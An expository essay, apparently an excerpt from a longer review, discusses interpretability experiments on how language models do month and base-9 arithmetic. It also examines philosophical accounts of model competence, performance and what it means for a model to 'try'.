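Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" These questions are familiar rather than counterfactual, but answering them still requires converting an ordinary sum into a month. August is the eighth month, 8 + 6 is 14, and the fourteenth month is February of the next year.

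Llama answered all questions correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of them when the sum was higher. Accuracy was 68 percent when the answer fell in the second year and 31 percent when it fell in the third. If Llama answered by moving around its internal circle of months, passing December should not have lowered its accuracy.

To find out what the model was doing instead, the researchers used patching. They took the layer 18 activations for "6 + 8 =" and copied the part that held the sum into an unrelated question about months. Llama then tended to answer "February". Across many such sums, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly.

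Patching in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, made Llama tend to answer 14. Llama gave the predicted number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month.

The patched activations also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September, so at layer 18 they held the sum and not yet the month. The researchers had found the relevant part of the activations separately for each task by training a search method, which could have picked up something peculiar to that task. This is unlikely, because patching worked between tasks.

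The two tasks also share the 28 neurons that add on circles. These are only about 0.2 percent of the neurons in layer 18, but they did most of the layer's addition. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary addition and for calendar and clock questions that go no further than one full cycle ahead:

| Task | Normal | The 28 switched off | All others in the layer switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
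| Ordinary addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |

The same small group of neurons matters for all four tasks. But without those neurons, Llama still got 37 percent of the month questions right, when guessing would give about 8 percent, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

The results for weekdays are harder to explain. Patching between weekdays and numbers worked well only if the researchers assumed that Llama counts Monday as 5, and they don't know why it would.

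### The right sum behind a wrong month

Llama often got questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. October is the tenth month, so the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions that Llama got wrong into addition problems, the model produced the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions.

That is similar to the rate for month questions in general, so Llama probably did the addition correctly. It seems to have reached 30 and then failed to convert it to June. Its wrong answers were also often off by the same number of months, which fits a faulty conversion better than random errors in the addition.

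An unfinished calculation explains these results just as well as a suppressed procedure, and it doesn't require a competing answer. Both explanations fit the fact that the model had correct information that did not reach its answer. If a procedure had been suppressed, however, there should be traces of the right answer, June. The researchers recovered the number 30, not June, and nothing in these experiments shows that Llama ever computed the month.

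The conversion step may also be quite narrow. Llama did badly with most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24, when the researchers asked directly for modular arithmetic in questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", which asks for the remainder after dividing by 12. The answer is 2, which corresponds to February in a calendar question. Llama did worse on these explicit questions than on the calendar and clock questions, even when the sums stayed in the same range.

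A general conversion procedure would take the length of the cycle as an input and should help with both kinds of question. Llama may instead have learned separate associations for the calendar, such as a link from 14 to February. That could explain why accuracy was lower for sums in the third year, which people rarely need, although those sums also require subtracting 12 twice. Some failures could also have come from misunderstanding the "mod" notation, since there was no comprehension check. Studying how the model gets from the sum to the month would settle this, but the researchers did not do so.

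### Why a correction fits better than either simple reading

Both experiments found traces of the default answer when the model answered correctly, as the default-then-correct account predicts. Feucht and colleagues found one directly, by recovering 14 from a question whose answer is February. In off-by-one addition, the evidence is the ordinary scores in the early layers and an "add one" operation that works on any number. In both cases, the model used the ordinary sum to produce the right answer instead of having to choose between the two.

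Some of the evidence does support the suppressed-procedure reading. All six models learned from the examples to add an extra one and did so on new sums, so they had not just memorized ordinary answers. Gemma's last layers also shifted its output toward the ordinary sum, as a default prior would. A stronger shift could keep a properly computed correction from appearing in the answer. This may have happened in some of the base-8 failures, since Ye, Jia and Ren did not check Gemma for internal traces of 50 when it answered 48.

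The limits of the models' corrections support the heuristics-only reading. Models could add other fixed amounts to a sum, but Gemma and Llama 3 generally did worse as the amount grew. In base 8, the correction depends on the digits, and Gemma missed it about three times in four. Ye, Jia and Ren suggest that the model can learn a simple shift from examples but has trouble learning when to apply it. Llama showed a similar limit in modular arithmetic, where it could adjust sums in a familiar setting but not when the prompt stated the rule.

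These models' corrections are moderately general. The heads that add one in Gemma changed their output when the examples required adding two or subtracting one, so they took the size of the shift as an input. This makes them more flexible than a default-specific heuristic, but much less general than a procedure that takes any base as an input and works out the right correction for each column.

### Networks that take the base as an input

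Transformers can learn a procedure of this kind. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to convert numbers up to 999 into any base from 2 to 30. The network received a number, a base and a position, and had to give the digit in that position. For 81 in base 9, the digits are 1, 0 and 0.

Three networks averaged 99.83 percent on combinations of number and base that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the networks can't simply have memorized them. The result does not extend to larger numbers or to bases above 30. The task was conversion, not addition, but a model that can convert in both directions can add in any base by converting the numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the sum back.

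Training on a changed rule doesn't always teach a network to use it. Ye, Jia and Ren trained small transformers on an even mixture of ordinary and off-by-one sums, with five examples before each question. The networks got roughly half of each kind right, apparently because they could not infer from the examples which rule applied. When trained on ordinary and off-by-two sums instead, the networks gave the off-by-one answer 76 percent of the time, as if they had averaged the two rules. Larger language models must have learned to use such examples by training on more than sums.

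Training data also affect how a network represents numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to six digits in base 10, 15 or 16. From the base-10 model, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10; from the base-15 model, they could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The decimal circles in Llama therefore probably come from the decimal numbers in its training text.

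In the base-16 model, the probes did no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor, such as 3 and 5 for 15, while 16 does not. Neither do 8 and 9. If the explanation is right, a model could learn to add in base 9 without developing the neat circles that researchers have found for base 10. Researchers could then look for a circle with a period of 9, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the model had no base-9 procedure.

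### Other tasks, larger models and written steps

A default-then-correct procedure makes sense only when the new answer can be worked out from the old one, as it can in addition. Some counterfactual tasks don't allow this. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a fact, such as the capital of a country, and then asked about that fact. A model only has to copy the stated answer from the prompt or recall the usual one. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the one-line statement, the stated answer became more probable in every model, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Copying and recall seem to compete here, as instruction and prior do in the suppressed-procedure reading.

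The evidence for corrections in addition comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The prompts were short and the models answered immediately. Much larger models may make better corrections, or use methods that don't start from the base-10 sum. Either could explain their success on simple sums in unusual bases.

A model that writes out its steps has more ways to add. When the reasoning model studied by Nguyen and colleagues tried to add 66 and 50 column by column in base 7, it added a column's digits in base 10 and then divided by 7 to convert the sum. If the model repeats this step for every column and puts the digits together correctly, the method works for long numbers and for whatever base it is given. The network itself only needs to be good at small base-10 sums and divisions.

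Nguyen and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested usually answered sums in unusual bases with a short, direct solution, even though longer reasoning helped. On simple questions about capital cities, the models tended to reason at length, which lowered their accuracy. The same network can therefore follow a general method in one answer and skip it in the next, and an analysis of immediate answers would not reveal this.

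## Whether a suppressed procedure counts as an ability

Suppose a model has a general procedure for adding in any base, but its default prior overrides that procedure about four times out of five, so it usually answers 89 when given 27 + 62 in base 9. Two researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model can add in base 9, because they mean different things by "can". One might mean that the model has the method, and the other that it usually gets the sum right. The meaning they choose affects what a low counterfactual score is evidence of.

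### Slips and missing knowledge

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but made a slip. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

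People also make errors by giving a default answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's, but this is poor evidence that they don't know the story.

Wu and colleagues similarly credit people with the competence even when they make mistakes on counterfactual tasks under time pressure. By the same reasoning, a model could have the competence and still answer 89.

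Chomsky's definition raises the question of whether a network knows anything at all. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this question by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely actual behavior meets that standard. They complain that researchers readily suspect that a language model with a good score lacks the competence, but seldom ask whether a model with a bad score has it.

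### Three other causes of failure

Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can make a competent model fail, one of which is an auxiliary demand. To test whether models track grammatical agreement, Hu and Frank asked them which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, which often produced better results. A model can evidently track agreement without being good at answering questions about grammar.

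Another cause is too little computation. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the researcher chooses. In one sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. It favored "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. Its parameters and the prompt stayed the same, so the extra processing can't have taught it anything.

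The third cause is interference, which memorized answers caused in the small network trained on modular addition. Millière and Rathkopf compare interference to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other get in the way. The suppressed-procedure reading of a performance gap attributes the gap to interference.

Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes, and such a failure doesn't count against the competence. This criterion is hard to apply to base 9 because two different faults could make a model answer 89 to 27 + 62, when the right answer is 100. One is a stored association between 27 + 62 and 89. That association plays no role when the model works out 100 by carrying in base 9, so an error that comes from it is interference. The other is a fault in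 whatever part of the model takes "base 9" from the prompt and sets the base for the procedure. The model needs that part for every right answer, so its failure would be a weakness in the competence itself. Probably only evidence from inside the model can distinguish the two faults.

### Methods that start from the base-10 sum

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model with a general algorithm for addition would be competent at it, however strange the algorithm looked, but a model that looked up every sum in a memorized table would not, because it would fail on new sums.

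By this standard, a procedure that produces the default answer and then corrects it can be a genuine competence if it works out the corrections from the base. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a route may itself be a sign of overfitting. This seems too strict if the corrections are reliable, since it would also count against a person who converts to base 10 and back.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a related mistake, the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", which is to conclude that a model doesn't understand a task because it uses a crude shortcut. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it makes a rough estimate that the sum is near 92, then combines this with the sum's last digit to get the exact answer. The base-10 sum could similarly be a useful step in base-9 addition, even though it is the wrong answer.

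The failures of a default-then-correct procedure are harder to excuse. When the model leaves out the correction and answers 89, an essential part of the method has failed. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, that is a flaw in the competence, unless some other process suppressed the correction. Gemma 2 9B's method for base 8 could have worked in principle, but the model left out the correction too often to count as competent on that evidence.

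Queloz and Beckmann treat the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as general and reliable, and argue that it supports trusting the model on many kinds of addition as long as the circuit controls the output. But on the calendar questions, Llama often added correctly and still named the wrong month, so the circuit gives some reason to trust the sum but much less reason to trust the month.

### Whether any failure could be excused

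If a bad score never counts against competence, nobody can show that a model lacks an ability, because someone could always say that something must have interfered. The usual reply is that a claim of interference needs evidence other than the failure it is supposed to explain.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare competing explanations. Suppose a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. The best explanation may be that the student memorized the first teacher's questions. To still credit the student with the ability to do arithmetic, we would need a better explanation of the failures than a lack of ability. Some failures of language models do have such an explanation. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". Anyone can check how a model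 divides up words without looking at its mistakes.

Allowing for obstacles can also strengthen the case that a competence is missing. Firestone recalls that chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing removed the vocal obstacle, his failure was better evidence of a real limit than the earlier failures to speak.

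Vo and colleagues' hint about animals with an unusual number of legs had a similar effect on o4-mini. Most of the answers giving the usual number of legs disappeared, but few of the new answers were right. Anyone who argues that the model has a suppressed ability to count the legs therefore needs a second explanation for the new errors, with separate evidence to support it.

The excuse that a working procedure was suppressed is sometimes very well supported. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Rai and colleagues (2025) on language models that made mistakes when balancing parentheses. The models contained both reliable and unreliable mechanisms for the task, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent in some cases. The researchers helped by choosing which mechanisms to amplify, but those mechanisms were already in the models.

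Many image-recognition networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the subject, the networks classified by shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that texture-based networks could have used shape but didn't need to. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that they could learn to use shape, because retraining changes a network and may have created the competence. Similarly, if GPT-4 could add in base 9 after training on thousands of base-9 sums, that would not show that it could do so before.

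### A person who keeps answering in base 10

A student might be able to explain how to carry in base 9 and correct other people's base-9 sums, yet write 89 for 27 + 62 whenever she does the sum herself. If a "base 9!" note on her desk fixes this, most people would say she can add in base 9 and is careless. If she reads the note, knows about the habit and keeps writing 89 week after week, we would still say she knows how base-9 addition works, but many of us would hesitate to say she can do it.

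Language models can show a similar split. In an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first and third lines rhyme. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

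Whether resisting the usual answer is part of the ability depends on what the test is for. When psychologists test whether children can reason about quantities, for example, they treat blurting out the first answer as a separate problem because it isn't what they want to measure. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model has a method for carrying in base 9 can do the same.

Counterfactual tests usually have the broader aim of finding out whether a skill still works when a familiar assumption changes. In most of them, the solver has to set aside a familiar answer. A model that can't do this reliably lacks part of what the test is meant to measure, even if it has a perfect method for adding in base 9. Its low score would then be good evidence that its skill at addition doesn't transfer reliably, but poor evidence that it has no general procedure. Wu and colleagues' results support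 the first conclusion more firmly than the second.

### Success when the model tries

One philosophical account of ability disregards occasions when a system wasn't really attempting the task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, which include the prompt and the way of choosing each token, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

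One proposed behavioral test checks whether a model is carrying out a procedure. The output should change when the researcher changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct only by coincidence. If the question becomes 24 + 34, a model that is following the instruction still answers 57, which shows that it wasn't adding.

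For base-9 addition, changing the base works better than changing one of the numbers. Replacing 27 with 26 isn't enough, because a model that adds in base 10 will also change its answer, from 89 to 88. But 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9 and 111 in base 8, so a model that answers 89 both times wasn't adding in the stated base. Harding and Sharadin would discard that answer and judge the model only on its other answers.

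In the toy model of suppressed procedures, the default prior prevails on 79 of every 100 conflict items. Discarding those leaves 21, of which the model gets 20 right. Its score rises from 20 percent on an ordinary test to 95 percent when counting only the items on which it "tries", so on this account it can add in base 9.

But a model that had memorized only a few base-9 sums could do just as well. It would give the base-10 answer to every other sum, the researcher would discard those answers, and the few that remained would all be right. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by requiring success across a range of questions, advising caution about models that rarely "try", and suggesting that researchers look at internal states in such cases. Repeating the test with some randomness in the answers would also help, because a suppressed procedure should sometimes succeed on almost any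 sum, while a memorized list should succeed on the same few every time.

The account also fits people less well than models. The student who keeps writing 89 is trying to add in base 9 in the everyday sense, and is annoyed by the result, but by the behavioral test she isn't trying. Harding and Sharadin say their account doesn't depend on the word "trying", but their conclusion that such a system "can" do the task is more persuasive if we picture someone who wasn't making an effort.

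### Best and dependable performance

A person who needs the answer to a base-9 sum may not care what the model could do under ideal conditions. If a model is right 20 percent of the time and its tries are independent, it has a 67 percent chance of getting a sum right at least once in five tries, but only a 0.03 percent chance of getting it right all five times.

Most tests of AI models put more weight on the first kind of success. Humanity's First Exam, a test from November 2026, measures the second. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it has 544 elementary questions about text and images and checks whether models can answer them, and slight variations on them, every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

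Comparing a model's score on a single try with its score under this stricter rule can show how dependable it is. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same ten, its stricter score is also 90. If it fails on different questions each time, its stricter score is lower, because it can answer some questions but doesn't do so every time. Humanity's First Exam has no default and counterfactual versions, so a difference between the two scores would not be a gap in Wu and colleagues' sense, but researchers could score base-9 sums the same way.

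The kind of performance that matters depends on how the model is used. A model needs to be right on the first try unless its user can check the answers, for example by converting a base-9 sum to base 10, and keep asking until one is correct. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting abilities be specific to a setting. A model might be able to add in base 9 with a well-chosen prompt, but lack that ability in an app whose users can't change the prompt. For harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, they note that even one success may be a concern. A dangerous procedure that a model usually suppresses should therefore count as an ability when assessing the model's risks, because someone may find the prompt that brings it out.

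### What a mixture of mechanisms lets a user trust

Past scores are a limited guide to new cases, so what happens inside the model still matters to users. Queloz and Beckmann separate the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the model's good mechanisms are. Hold is how reliably the model applies those mechanisms correctly and uses them to determine its output. A suppressed procedure for base 9 has depth but little hold, while well-learned base-10 heuristics have a firm hold but no depth in other bases. Both can lead to the same poor score in base 9, and a user shouldn't rely on either model for such sums.

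The distinction is more useful to someone who wants to improve the model. Queloz and Beckmann match different failures to different remedies, which would apply to base 9 roughly as follows:

| Problem | How it might look in base 9 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No sound method | The model has only base-10 sums | More basic training on text |
| The method stays inactive | It works in base 8 but never starts in base 9 | Further training to coordinate existing methods |
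| The model misapplies the method | It carries correctly but with the wrong base | The same |
| Other mechanisms outweigh it | The model computes 100 and outputs 89 | The same |
| Too little computation | The model answers before it can finish carrying | More reasoning before the answer |

A model that misapplies a sound representation is easily mistaken for one that lacks it. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan and concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map, because its directions sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later found an accurate map in its activations. The network misapplied this map when it had trouble keeping track of the taxi's position on unusually long routes and detours.

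In their view, an answer deserves trust if mechanisms that reflect the structure of the task control the output and the model has applied them correctly. The mechanisms needn't be the same every time. A model might use column addition for one base-9 sum and adjust the base-10 answer for the next, and both answers could be trustworthy. But this trust extends only to certain cases and conditions. Good results when a model has time to reason don't justify relying on its immediate answers.

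Few users can inspect a model's activations, and researchers can't yet fully explain the largest models. Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing behavior instead, by trying new and difficult cases and checking that the answer changes only when it should. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. If a model answers 100 in base 9 and 111 in base 8, does equally well on many other pairs of numbers, and still does so when the wording changes, a user has fair grounds for trusting it with two-digit sums, though ten-digit sums would need a separate test.
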